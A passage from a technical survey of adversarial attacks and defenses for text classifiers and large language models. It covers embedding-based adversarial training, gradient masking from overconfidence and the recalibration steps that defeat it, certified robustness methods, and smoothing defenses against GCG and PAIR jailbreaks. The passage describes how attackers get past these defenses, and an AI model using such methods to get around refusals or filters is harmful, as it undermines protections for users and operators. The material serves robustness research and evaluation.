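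Hauser and colleagues' title, "BERT is Robust!", also goes further than their evidence. Their full defense adds a step that classifies eight randomly altered copies of each text and combines the results, which brings attack success below 5%. But the attacks targeted the classifier without this step, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would be attacking the whole system.

### Which theorems the attack papers cite

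The two attack papers by Ni and colleagues, the A2T paper and the paper by Hauser and colleagues do not cite the convergence theorems of Wang and colleagues or Gao and colleagues. Four papers are too few to show that the rest of the field ignores the theorems, but two of them recommend retraining and one proposes a full training method.

These papers rely on experiments and on the general reputation of adversarial training. Yoo and Qi cite Mądry and colleagues for the training recipe, not for a convergence result. In the Fraud's Bargain paper, Ni and colleagues call adversarial retraining a promising way to improve accuracy and robustness. They cite three papers for this claim, which are about robust clustering, privacy-preserving feature extraction and game-theoretic adversarial learning.

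*Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), a paper on defending text classifiers, cites a "Wang et al." paper about misclassified examples, which is different from the Wang et al. paper containing the convergence theorem. The term "adversarial training" also has different meanings. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) describes it as training models "with additional parameters", which has little to do with the min-max objective.

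The theorems add little support for retraining. Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes a fresh attack at every update. Gao and colleagues' theorem allows a fixed batch, but it guarantees at most a low loss on the texts in that batch, not on those a new attack would find.

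## Perturbing word embeddings, and robustness that was only overconfidence

Word-substitution attacks need hundreds of queries per text, but computing the gradient with respect to a text's embeddings takes one backward pass. Each training update can therefore include an attack on the current weights, as it does for images. Researchers first used this method to make text classifiers more accurate, and only later to make them harder to fool. Some of the robustness they measured arose because the classifiers were so confident that attacks got no usable signal about which word to change.

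### A method for better accuracy

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, trained a recurrent network, which reads a text one word at a time. Join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector s, and let y be the correct label. The perturbation is

$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\ln p(y\mid s;\theta).$$

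The vector g points in the direction that increases the probability of the correct label fastest, and r is a step of length ε in the opposite direction. If g = (3, 4) and ε = 0.5, then r = (−0.3, −0.4). Training minimizes the loss at s plus the loss at s + r. Miyato and colleagues also rescale the embeddings to a fixed variance, because the network could otherwise make r negligible by learning very large embeddings.

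On IMDB movie reviews, adversarial training lowered the error rate from 7.39% to 6.21%. Training with random noise instead of the adversarial perturbation r gave 7.20%. An average review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, for a total of about 61,000 dimensions. A random direction in that many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so to first order, random noise typically changes the loss about 1/250 as much as r does. Adversarial training also separated the embeddings of words that fit the same sentences but differ in meaning. "Good" was the fourth nearest neighbor of "bad" after ordinary training and the 36th after adversarial training.

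Miyato and colleagues wrote that the method was not meant as a defense, since a perturbed embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to transformers, and it was not meant as a defense either. It perturbs the embeddings with PGD, taking K steps of length α along the gradient inside a ball of radius ε. The backward pass at each step also yields the gradient for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these K weight gradients and then updates the weights once. Because the average includes the weak perturbations from early steps, FreeLB minimizes a quantity lower than the robust loss even if its last step finds the worst point in the ball. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, it raised BERT's score from 78.3 to 79.4.

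### Points that match no word

A perturbed embedding usually falls between the embeddings of real words. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker who can move embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who must substitute real words. This is true only if the ball of allowed perturbations contains the embeddings of all the substitutes. Suppose "boring" is at (0, 0), "dull" at (1, 0) and "tedious" at (0, 1). A ball of radius 0.5 around "boring" contains neither substitute, so a network could resist every perturbation in it and still fail on both words. A ball of radius 1 contains both, but most of it lies in other directions.

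*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) restricts the attack to the convex hull of a word and its synonyms, which in this example is the triangle between the three points. The triangle has an area of 0.5. The smallest box around the points, which earlier defenses used, has an area of 1, and the ball has an area of 3.14. The difference grows quickly with dimension. With ten substitutes, one along each of ten axes, the hull fills less than one three-millionth of the box's volume.

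Their method, Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), writes each perturbed embedding as a weighted average of the synonyms' embeddings v_j:

$$\hat v=\sum_j w_j v_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}.$$

The attack adjusts the numbers u_j by gradient steps and needs no projection, because the weights w_j are always positive and add up to 1. Most of the resulting weighted averages still match no word, so the attack's objective also includes a penalty proportional to the entropy −Σ w_j ln w_j. The entropy is 0 when one word has all the weight and 0.69 when two words share it equally. For a convolutional network on IMDB, adding the penalty raised accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

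The hull contains every allowed substitution, so the highest loss over the hull is at least as high as the highest over real texts. But the gradient search may not find the hull's maximum, and with the penalty it no longer optimizes for it.

ASCC raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under a genetic word-substitution attack from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 92.2% to 77.5%. Much of the protection is in the embeddings. When Dong and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, in the ordinary way, it scored 7.9% under attack with standard word vectors and 73.4% with frozen vectors from ASCC. In all these tests, the defense used the same synonym list as the attack.

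### A benchmark with common rules

Papers on text defenses had tested them against different attacks with different limits, so nobody could compare the results. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, tested ten existing defenses on BERT under one set of rules:

- The altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.84 to the original.
- Each word has at most 50 substitutes.
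- The attack may change at most 30% of the words in AG News articles and 10% in the much longer IMDB reviews.
- It may make at most 50 queries per word of text, or about 2,200 for an average news article.
- The defense may not use the attacker's synonym list.

They ran TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes typos with word substitutions, on 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts and the lowest accuracy under any of the three attacks. SAFER, one of the defenses, classifies many copies of a text, each with some words replaced by random synonyms, and combines the results.

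| Defense | AG News, unaltered | AG News, lowest under attack | IMDB, unaltered | IMDB, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 5.3% |
| Retraining on adversarial texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 7.4% |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7% | 24.8% | 93.2% | 18.9% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 21.7% |
| ASCC | 92.3% | 28.2% | 87.8% | 11.0% |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 38.5% |
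| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 41.8% | 93.2% | 39.9% |

The benchmark's own addition, FreeLB++, is FreeLB without the limit ε on the size of the perturbation and with up to 30 attack steps. Each step has a fixed length α, so the perturbation is at most tα long after t steps, and the number of steps sets the size of the region the attack searches. Researchers had chosen small values of ε, such as 0.01, because they wanted accuracy on ordinary text. When Li and colleagues raised ε from 0.01 to 1 in PGD training, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 21.8% to 45.2%, and accuracy on unaltered text stayed at about 95%.

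Until then, researchers had thought that perturbing embeddings improved accuracy but did little for robustness. The benchmark results suggest that the perturbations had been too small, which fits the example of a ball that contains no substitutes. FreeLB++'s advantage over other defenses is smaller than the headline figures imply. On AG News, it beats retraining by 12.9 points under TextFooler alone, but by only 3.2 when each method is judged by the lowest of its three scores. On IMDB, it leads SAFER by 1.4 points.

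Access to the attacker's synonym list made a large difference, but a real defender cannot know which list an attacker will use. On AG News under TextFooler, ASCC scored 39.0% with the attacker's list and 28.2% with its own.

SAFER's accuracy depended even more on how it combined the copies' outputs. Under TextFooler, it reached 31.8% when it averaged their class scores and 78.6% when it used each class's share of their votes as its probability. The copies nearly always agreed, so the vote shares were close to 0 or 1 and hardly moved when the attack changed a word. Li and colleagues therefore recommend averaging scores in evaluations.

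### How extreme confidence hides the signal

Raina and colleagues showed that a single classifier can have the same effect without any voting. A classifier turns its scores l₁, …, l_C for the C classes into probabilities with a softmax, which can include a temperature T:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{l_i/T}}.$$

The class with the highest score has the highest probability at every temperature T, so changing T does not change the classifier's predictions. If the classifier misclassifies a text at one temperature, it misclassifies it at all of them.

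In a two-class example, the correct class scores 3 higher than the other. An attack tries two substitutes for a word. Substitute A narrows the gap to 2 and substitute B narrows it to 2.9, so A is the better choice for the attack.

| Text | Score gap | Probability of correct class, T = 1 | Probability of correct class, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 0.953 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Substitute A | 2.0 | 0.881 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
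| Substitute B | 2.9 | 0.948 | 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

At T = 1, the attack easily picks A. At T = 0.1, the probabilities still differ, but only slightly. In the 32-bit format that most neural networks use, the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a computer stores all three probabilities as exactly 1. TextFooler keeps the substitute that most lowers this probability, so it would have no basis for choosing one. Gradient attacks that use the probability also fail, because of gradient masking.

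A very high temperature pushes both probabilities towards one half. At T = 1,000,000, the original text has a probability of 0.50000075 and substitute A has 0.50000050. These differ by about four of the smallest steps the format can record near one half, so part of the signal survives. This may be why, in the experiments, underconfidence protected classifiers much less than overconfidence did.

To measure the disruption, Raina and colleagues compared how TextFooler ranked the words in each text before and after they made a classifier overconfident. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, although the two versions of the classifier made identical predictions.

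### Recalibrating before the attack

An attacker who can read the scores can undo the effect:

1. Take a set of labeled texts and find the temperature at which the classifier's probabilities fit the labels best.
2. Divide the scores by this temperature and attack the resulting classifier.
3. Submit the adversarial texts to the original classifier, which makes the same errors.

The main experiments used DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on short movie reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The attacks included TextFooler and DeepWordBug, which introduces typos. The table gives accuracy under each attack, before and after recalibration.

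| Training | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.82% → 17.80% | 20.11% → 20.05% |
| Ordinary, low temperature added afterwards | 54.35% → 17.82% | 65.60% → 21.64% |
| Ordinary, normalized gradients | 47.22% → 18.79% | 59.10% → 21.11% |
| PGD on embeddings | 19.92% → 19.90% | 26.05% → 26.10% |
| PGD on embeddings, normalized gradients | 58.02% → 17.73% | 67.02% → 25.74% |
| FreeLB | 19.51% → 19.50% | 24.52% → 24.54% |
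| Retraining on DeepWordBug's output | 22.36% → 22.36% | 37.43% → 37.45% |

The classifier in the second row is the clearest case. It makes exactly the same predictions as the one in the first row, so its true robust accuracy is the same, but its measured accuracy under TextFooler was three times as high.

Fitting the temperature to the labels barely lowered an extremely underconfident classifier's accuracy under DeepWordBug, from 32.18% to 31.52%. Raina and colleagues then searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug succeeded most often on separate texts, and accuracy fell to 21.98%.

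The illusion appeared in training schemes that normalize the weight gradient, which means rescaling it to length one before each update. Cross-entropy gradients normally shrink as a classifier becomes confident, and the updates shrink with them. Normalization keeps the updates large, which probably lets the scores go on growing. It raised average confidence on unaltered reviews from 97.08% to 99.96% in ordinary training. With normalization, PGD, FreeLB, ASCC and retraining all showed the illusion, and without it none of them did. (The figures for ASCC with normalization after recalibration match those for ASCC without it before recalibration to the last decimal, standard deviations included, so one set is probably a copy of the other.)

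Reusing texts that fooled a different classifier is a weaker test than recalibrating the classifier and attacking it directly. With TextFooler, texts that fooled the ordinary DeBERTa reduced one overconfident classifier's accuracy to 52.47%, while attacking that classifier after recalibration reduced it to 18.36%.

### Several adversarial examples per step

That overconfident classifier was trained with the method of Latorre and colleagues, which combines the gradients at several adversarial examples because a step based on only one can raise the robust loss. Searching for several adversarial texts at every step would be too slow, so Raina and colleagues ran PGD on the embeddings from three starting points, taking three steps from each. They then combined the three weight gradients and scaled the result to length one, as the original method does.

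Accuracy under DeepWordBug appeared to rise from 20.11% to 66.73%, but recalibration reduced it to 22.89%. Clipping the gradient instead of normalizing it brought the classifier's confidence back to normal, so the normalization had caused the overconfidence, not the combination of gradients.

Longer attacks during training gave some real benefit. With five steps from each of three starting points, recalibrated accuracy under DeepWordBug was 32.90%, compared with 26.10% for ordinary five-step PGD training. But the standard deviation was 6.3 points, and using five starting points instead of three lowered accuracy to 27.95%. The experiments give no clear evidence that combining gradients helps text classifiers.

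Changing the temperature during training worked better. Training at T = 200 with normalized gradients raised recalibrated accuracy from 18.79% to 26.83% under TextFooler and from 21.11% to 35.18% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. Raina and colleagues suggest that the high temperature forces the classifier to push the class scores further apart. Scaling all the scores uniformly cannot explain the gain, because recalibration would undo the scaling.

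### A stronger attack and a faster defense

Recalibration repairs the signal, but the attack may still search poorly. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) introduces an attack that uses gradients to choose the positions and the substitutes together. It gives every position a probability of changing and every candidate word a probability of replacing the original. At each step it samples 20 texts from these probabilities, averages the gradients of the attack loss over them, and updates the probabilities. The loss is the amount by which the original class's score exceeds the next highest score, plus a penalty for unlikely words. Because the loss uses scores instead of class probabilities, a saturated softmax does not flatten it.

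On SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences, TextGrad fooled an ordinary BERT classifier 93.5% of the time. It fooled a PGD-trained classifier 89.0% of the time and a FreeLB-trained one 92.2%, both trained without the norm limit, as in the 2021 benchmark. TextFooler's success rates against the same three classifiers were 82.8%, 74.3% and 72.0%. Most of the protection that FreeLB appeared to give against TextFooler on this dataset was missing against TextGrad. Some of TextGrad's successes may be invalid, since it takes its substitutes from a masked language model, as BERT-Attack and BAE do.

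Hou and colleagues also trained BERT on fresh TextGrad attacks. Its lowest accuracy under four attacks was 27.6%, compared with 6.0% for ordinary training and 10.2% for PGD training. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.1% to 80.4%, a much larger loss than embedding perturbation usually causes.

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, reduced the computation needed for the training attack. They found that one-step and multi-step perturbations of IMDB reviews have the same sign in over 90% of their entries. Their method, FAT, takes a single step, starting in the direction of the perturbation it found for the same text in the previous epoch. Each update needs two backward passes instead of the six for five-step PGD, so 30 epochs of FAT take as much computation as 10 of PGD.

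FAT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was 70.8%, against 26.3% for PGD training and 24.5% for ordinary training. Yang and colleagues took the last two figures from another paper, and they report no results for ordinary training over 30 epochs or for recalibrated models. Longer training can make a classifier more confident, so part of the difference may reflect overconfidence rather than robustness. Under GBDA, an attack with full access to the network, FAT scored 46.8% on IMDB and ordinary training 0.4%, which suggests that much of the gain is real. On AG News, FAT's accuracy was 62.3% under TextFooler but only 26.5% under GBDA.

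### What an evaluation must include

Every defended classifier and the undefended one it is compared with need recalibration before the attack. The overconfident copy of an ordinary classifier is also a useful control. It is known to be as robust as the original, so an evaluation that gives it a higher score is flawed. This resembles the 2022 check for image classifiers that runs an attack on a model known to have adversarial examples.

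Attacks that target the gap between class scores avoid much of the problem. For images, Bunzel's 2026 catalog ranks models by AutoAttack, which includes a loss built from ratios of score differences, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. But a failed gradient attack is weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images, because gradients guide a search over words less well, as Rando and colleagues noted in 2025. Evaluating a text classifier therefore requires both query-based and gradient-based attacks, each run until more steps no longer raise the success rate.

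An evaluation must include attacks that were not used to train the defense, with synonyms that were not available to it. It should report accuracy on unaltered text alongside the lowest accuracy under attack, and the undefended classifier should be trained for the same number of epochs as the defended one. People also need to check a sample of the texts from successful attacks, because an attack that changes the correct answer does not show that the classifier failed.

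## Training text models whose robustness can be proved

Attacking a text classifier gives only an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, obtained a lower bound. For each text, they computed a number that the loss cannot exceed under any allowed substitution, and trained classifiers to make that number small. Their method works for small networks, but its bounds become too loose for transformers. For transformers, researchers have instead classified randomly altered copies of the text and taken a vote. Recent papers extend this voting method to large language models, but their guarantees either depend on how known attacks behave or use an incorrect formula.

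### Computing a bound from above

In the threat model of Jia and colleagues, an attacker may replace every word with one of up to eight near-synonyms. Half of the IMDB movie reviews have at least 10³¹ allowed versions, far too many to check one by one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead uses a single pass through the network to compute, for every unit, an interval that contains all the values the unit could take.

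Suppose a unit computes z = 2x − 3y + 0.1, where x lies in [0.2, 0.6] and y in [−0.1, 0.3]. The lowest z comes from the lowest x and the highest y, which gives 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.4. The highest comes from the highest x and the lowest y, which gives 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.6. So z lies in [−0.4, 1.6]. A ReLU changes this interval to [0, 1.6], which the next layer takes as input.

The first intervals come from the smallest box that contains the embeddings of a word and all its substitutes. The last one limits the loss. If the classifier is right even at the worst end of that interval, the text has a certificate. Let U(θ) be the average of the upper ends over the training data. Then

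$$\text{training-attack loss}\;\le\;R(\theta)\;\le\;U(\theta).$$

Adversarial training lowers the quantity on the left. Jia and colleagues instead minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and U(θ), and a low U(θ) guarantees a low robust loss. They start with narrow intervals and widen them during training, because using full-width intervals from the start lowered certified accuracy by five points.

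### Certified and attacked accuracy

The table compares this method with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four versions of each training text with random substitutions. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly changes and recombines altered texts. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier provably gets right under every allowed substitution. A model's true robust accuracy on the test texts therefore lies between the values in the last two columns.

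| Data and model | Training | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional network | Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Augmented | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Interval bound | 74.2% | 75.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Ordinary | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Augmented | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Interval bound | 63.0% | 64.7% |
| SNLI, attention model | Ordinary | 1.4% | 40.3% |
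| SNLI, attention model | Augmented | 1.4% | 70.8% |
| SNLI, attention model | Interval bound | 72.4% | 73.7% |

A stronger attack within this threat model could lower the accuracy of the convolutional network trained on the interval bound by at most 0.8 points. The augmented SNLI model does almost as well under attack as the interval-trained one, but its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%.

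Training for provable robustness reduced accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%. The interval-trained network classified only 86% of its unaltered training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Each epoch took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

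### Why the bounds loosen with depth

IBP treats the units in a layer as if they could all reach their extreme values at once. Suppose a layer replaces two numbers x and y with (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Applying the layer twice gives back x and y. If both start in [−1, 1], IBP gives [−1.41, 1.41] after one layer and [−2, 2] after two, although the true range after two layers is still [−1, 1]. After twelve such layers, IBP gives [−64, 64], which is 64 times too wide.

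Attention adds to the problem. It takes a weighted average over words, with weights that always add up to 1. Suppose two words both carry the value 1, and each word's attention score can range from −1 to 1. The average is 1 whatever the scores are. But IBP bounds each weight separately, between 0.12 and 0.88, so it puts the average between 0.24 and 1.76.

Training on the bound reduces this looseness in shallow networks by favoring weights that keep the intervals tight. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that this was not enough for BERT, where the IBP intervals grew exponentially with depth and gave no usable result.

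### Certifying by a vote over synonyms

Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common answer. If an attacker's change can affect only a limited share of the copies, a large enough lead in the vote proves that the answer will stay the same. This proof does not require analyzing the inside of the network.

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, make the copies by replacing every word with a random member of a set of up to 100 related words. Two synonyms have overlapping sets. Let q_i be the smallest overlap, as a share of the set, between word i's set and that of any of its synonyms. Even if the attacker replaces every word, a random copy of the altered text can be matched to an identical copy of the original with probability at least ∏q_i. Each class's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − ∏q_i, and the answer is safe if

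$$\text{lead of the correct class}>2\Big(1-\prod_i q_i\Big).$$

For example, if three words have overlaps of 0.9 and all the others have 1, the required lead is 2(1 − 0.729) = 0.54. A vote of 80% to 20% is enough, since its lead is 0.6. With a fourth such word the required lead rises to 0.69, and the same vote is not enough. Words in small synonym groups do not raise the required lead, because all members of the group share the same set.

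With BERT, this method certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews against any combination of substitutions, while ordinary BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. The certificate holds only if the defender knows the attacker's synonym table. Larger replacement sets overlap more but also distort the text more. With a convolutional network, sets of 20 words gave 88.5% accuracy on unaltered reviews and 65.6% certified accuracy; sets of 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%; and sets of 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%.

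### Masking words, and counting how many may change

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, removed the need for a synonym table. Their method, RanMASK, hides a random share of the words in each copy. A copy in which all the altered words happen to be hidden is identical to a copy of the original text. For a text of h words with k left visible, the probability that at least one of d altered words is visible is

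$$\Delta=1-\binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}.$$

Let p be the share of copies of the original text that get the right answer. The answer is safe if p − βΔ > ½, where β is the probability that a copy got the right answer before the change, given that it shows at least one of the words to be altered. If β is unknown, the conservative choice is β = 1.

The average AG News article has 43 words, and masking 90% of them leaves four visible. If an attacker changes four words, at least one altered word is visible in 33% of the masked copies. That share rises to 40% for five changed words and 52% for seven. A vote of p = 0.87 certifies the prediction against four changed words, since 0.87 − 0.33 = 0.54 is above 0.5, but not against five, since 0.87 − 0.40 = 0.47. Even a unanimous vote can't certify it against seven, since 1 − 0.52 = 0.48.

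Zeng and colleagues set β to p instead of 1, so the same vote certifies five words (0.87 − 0.87 × 0.40 = 0.52). They justify this with an experiment that averages over randomly chosen word positions. An attacker chooses the positions and may pick the words that the correct votes depend on, so Zeng and colleagues' certificates are weaker than a worst-case proof.

They report that at least half of the texts withstand any change to five words on AG News and two on SST2. These counts are probably one too high, because their published algorithm increases d until the condition fails and then returns the failing value. The same error appears in their results for 40% masking on AG News, where they report a median of one word. At that masking rate, any altered word is visible in about 60% of copies, so no vote could certify even a single change. The corrected medians would be four words on AG News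 and one on SST2.

Each certificate uses 5,000 masked copies and holds with 95% confidence. Accuracy on unaltered AG News articles was 91.1% with 90% masking and 96.2% with 40%. On SST2, the masking needed to certify robustness to the reported two changed words reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%, because hiding most of a short review often hides the word that expresses the sentiment. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank documents.

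### Successful attacks on RanMASK

Ni and colleagues ran their Reversible Jump Attack on BERT classifiers defended by RanMASK. The attack succeeded on 83.1% of IMDB reviews and 86.7% of SST2 sentences, compared with 100% and 98.7% without the defense. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports a 78.0% success rate on AG News for another attack, MAYA.

These results are compatible with the certificates. A certificate for four words doesn't cover an attack that changes five. Against undefended BERT, the Reversible Jump Attack changed 4.3% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 11 words in an average-length review. Ni and colleagues don't report how many words the attack changed in the defended tests or what masking rate they used. Zeng and colleagues used 30% masking in their own attack tests on these two datasets. At that rate, an altered word is visible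 in 70% of the copies, so no text can have a certificate for even one word. If Ni and colleagues used the same rate, none of the texts they attacked had a certificate.

A certificate for d words is wrong if changing at most d words can reverse the majority over a large number of copies. At 95% confidence, a few certificates may fail by chance, so refuting the method would require a failure rate clearly above 5%.

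Good results under attack don't show that a model can be certified, either. Certification is impossible with 5% masking, yet RanMASK on BERT scored 68.6% under TextFooler at that rate when it counted votes, compared with 51.9% at 90% masking. When it averaged the class scores instead, it scored 13.2% with 5% masking and 47.3% with 90%. Counting votes misleads the attack when there is little masking, as it did with SAFER in the 2021 benchmark.

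### Smoothing for large language models

SmoothLLM, a 2023 defense against jailbreaks, randomly changes some characters in each of several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formal certificate for SmoothLLM. The certificate covers attacks that append a suffix to a harmful request, and it assumes that changing at least k characters of the suffix always makes the attack fail. SAFER and RanMASK need no such assumption about the base model.

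Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna models with 7 billion parameters. Their attacks were suffixes from GCG, which uses gradients to search for effective tokens, and prompts from PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. Success rates fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters but did not reach zero. One fitted curve for GCG on Llama 2 levels off at 1.3%.

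They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k characters of the suffix have changed. In their example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defense changes 24 characters in each copy. The fitted curve gives ε = 0.05 for k = 6. About 97.8% of the copies have at least six changes in the suffix, so the attack fails on a single copy with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978 ≈ 0.93. With ten copies, the vote defeats the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

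That figure depends on ε, which comes from existing attacks. If an attacker found a suffix that still worked in 60% of the altered copies, the same ten-copy vote would stop it only 37% of the time. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their fitted curves may not hold for other attacks and models.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair each altered copy, for example by paraphrasing it or correcting its spelling, before the model sees it. Their theorem guarantees a defense success probability of at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability at least

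$$\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{2N}},$$

where N is the number of copies. For 95% success with ten copies, this is 0.89. With the two copies they suggest for faster use, it exceeds 1, so the theorem offers no such guarantee. It certifies no number of tokens, and whether a new attack meets the condition remains an empirical matter.

In tests on Vicuna, the defense reduced GCG's success rate from 95.2% to 0% and PAIR's from 98% to 20%. PAIR succeeded 22% of the time when it attacked the defended model directly. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell only from 38.1% to 36.7%, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 19.8%. Ten copies took 7.7 seconds, and one took 0.7 seconds.

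In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to masking and make no assumption about how attacks behave. Their method makes many copies of the prompt, keeps a random subset of the user's tokens in each, leaves the system prompt intact, and takes a vote across the copies on whether to refuse. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to judge prompts from the remaining tokens. They use 100,000 copies for each certificate and aim for 99.9% confidence.

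The reported certificates do not follow from the proof. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the altered tokens. The share of copies voting to refuse can fall by 1 − ρ while the share voting to comply rises by the same amount, so refusal is guaranteed only if its lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ). The proof reaches this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2ρ, which is lower by 1. A lead can't exceed 1, so the correct condition requires ρ to be above one half. At the recommended setting, which keeps 70% of the tokens, a single altered token appears in 70% of the copies, and those copies could outvote the rest.

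The table lists the reported medians next to the maximum number of edits that the correct condition allows when the vote is unanimous. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

| Tokens kept | Reported median of certified edits | Most edits the proof allows | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
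| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 68.3% |

A certificate for more than one token thus requires hiding at least about 70% of the prompt, which makes the model much less useful. The theorem also covers only changes that keep the prompt the same length, so it does not apply to an added suffix. The defense may still work in practice. Cheng and colleagues report that it reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2% when it kept 70% of tokens.

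### Guarantees before and after training

A convergence theorem predicts the outcome of a training procedure before anyone runs it, so it needs assumptions about the network, such as the strong concavity in Wang and colleagues' theorem or the extreme width in Gao and colleagues'.

A certificate applies to one trained model and one input. Jia and colleagues have no theorem that their training converges, but bad training only reduces the number of texts that get certificates and doesn't invalidate the certificates themselves. Robust overfitting can't invalidate them either, because IBP checks each new text directly. However, each input needs a separate computation, which may prove nothing. Unlike these certificates, SmoothLLM's again depends on an assumption that nobody can check for a new attack.

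A deployed classifier receives only the final text, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate for four words means that if the attacker changed at most four, the original text would have received the same answer. If the attacker changed ten, the answer can be wrong and still have a certificate.

### Are the certified alterations too narrow?

Critics can reply that certificates cover the wrong changes. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that theirs exclude insertions, deletions and paraphrases. RanMASK compares texts position by position, so inserting one word at the start of a 43-word article shifts every later word and can count as 43 changes. A paraphrase usually alters most positions too. Persuasive jailbreaks are even further from the certified set, because an attacker can write a new prompt around the same request instead of editing one the model refuses. In tests by Lin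 and colleagues, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna to 8.6%, but PAIR still succeeded 52% of the time.

Certifying larger numbers of edits would not solve this, because masking certificates cover any replacement, including ones that change the right answer. A one-word certificate on the review "I love this film" would require the classifier to label "I hate this film" as positive. Similarly, one harmful request that Lin and colleagues print has 14 words, and a model that provably refused it under any 14 word replacements would have to refuse every 14-word prompt, including a request for a recipe. Such a certificate is therefore useful only if it covers fewer replacements than it takes to make the request harmless, which may be only one or two.

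The objection is weaker for classifiers, such as spam filters, that face automated word substitution. In that setting, the likely alterations are closer to the certified set, and synonym lists leave out most replacements that would change the correct label. Jailbreaks have no agreed set of alterations for a certificate to cover.

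## Continuous adversarial training of large language models

Like a robustness certificate, the min-max objective needs a set of allowed alterations, which is hard to define for jailbreaks. Researchers have still adapted adversarial training to models that generate text, mostly by perturbing embeddings. The trained models resist many attacks much better, but stronger tests have jailbroken them on a large share of harmful requests. Many of the models also refuse harmless requests.

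### What changes when the model generates text

An attacker of a language model wants a harmful answer instead of a wrong label, and may use any prompt to get it. Training also has to preserve ordinary answers, because a model that refused everything would be safe from jailbreaks but useless.

Each safety example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. Let p(a | x) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer a to prompt x. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write the objective as

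$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{-\ln p(y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{toward}}+\underbrace{\ln p(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)}_{\text{away}}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\underbrace{-\ln p(a\mid u)}_{\text{utility}}\big].$$

The attack picks the allowed alteration δ that makes the harmful answer ỹ most likely. The toward term then rewards the refusal, and the away term penalizes the harmful answer. The utility term uses ordinary conversations, each with a prompt u and a good answer a.

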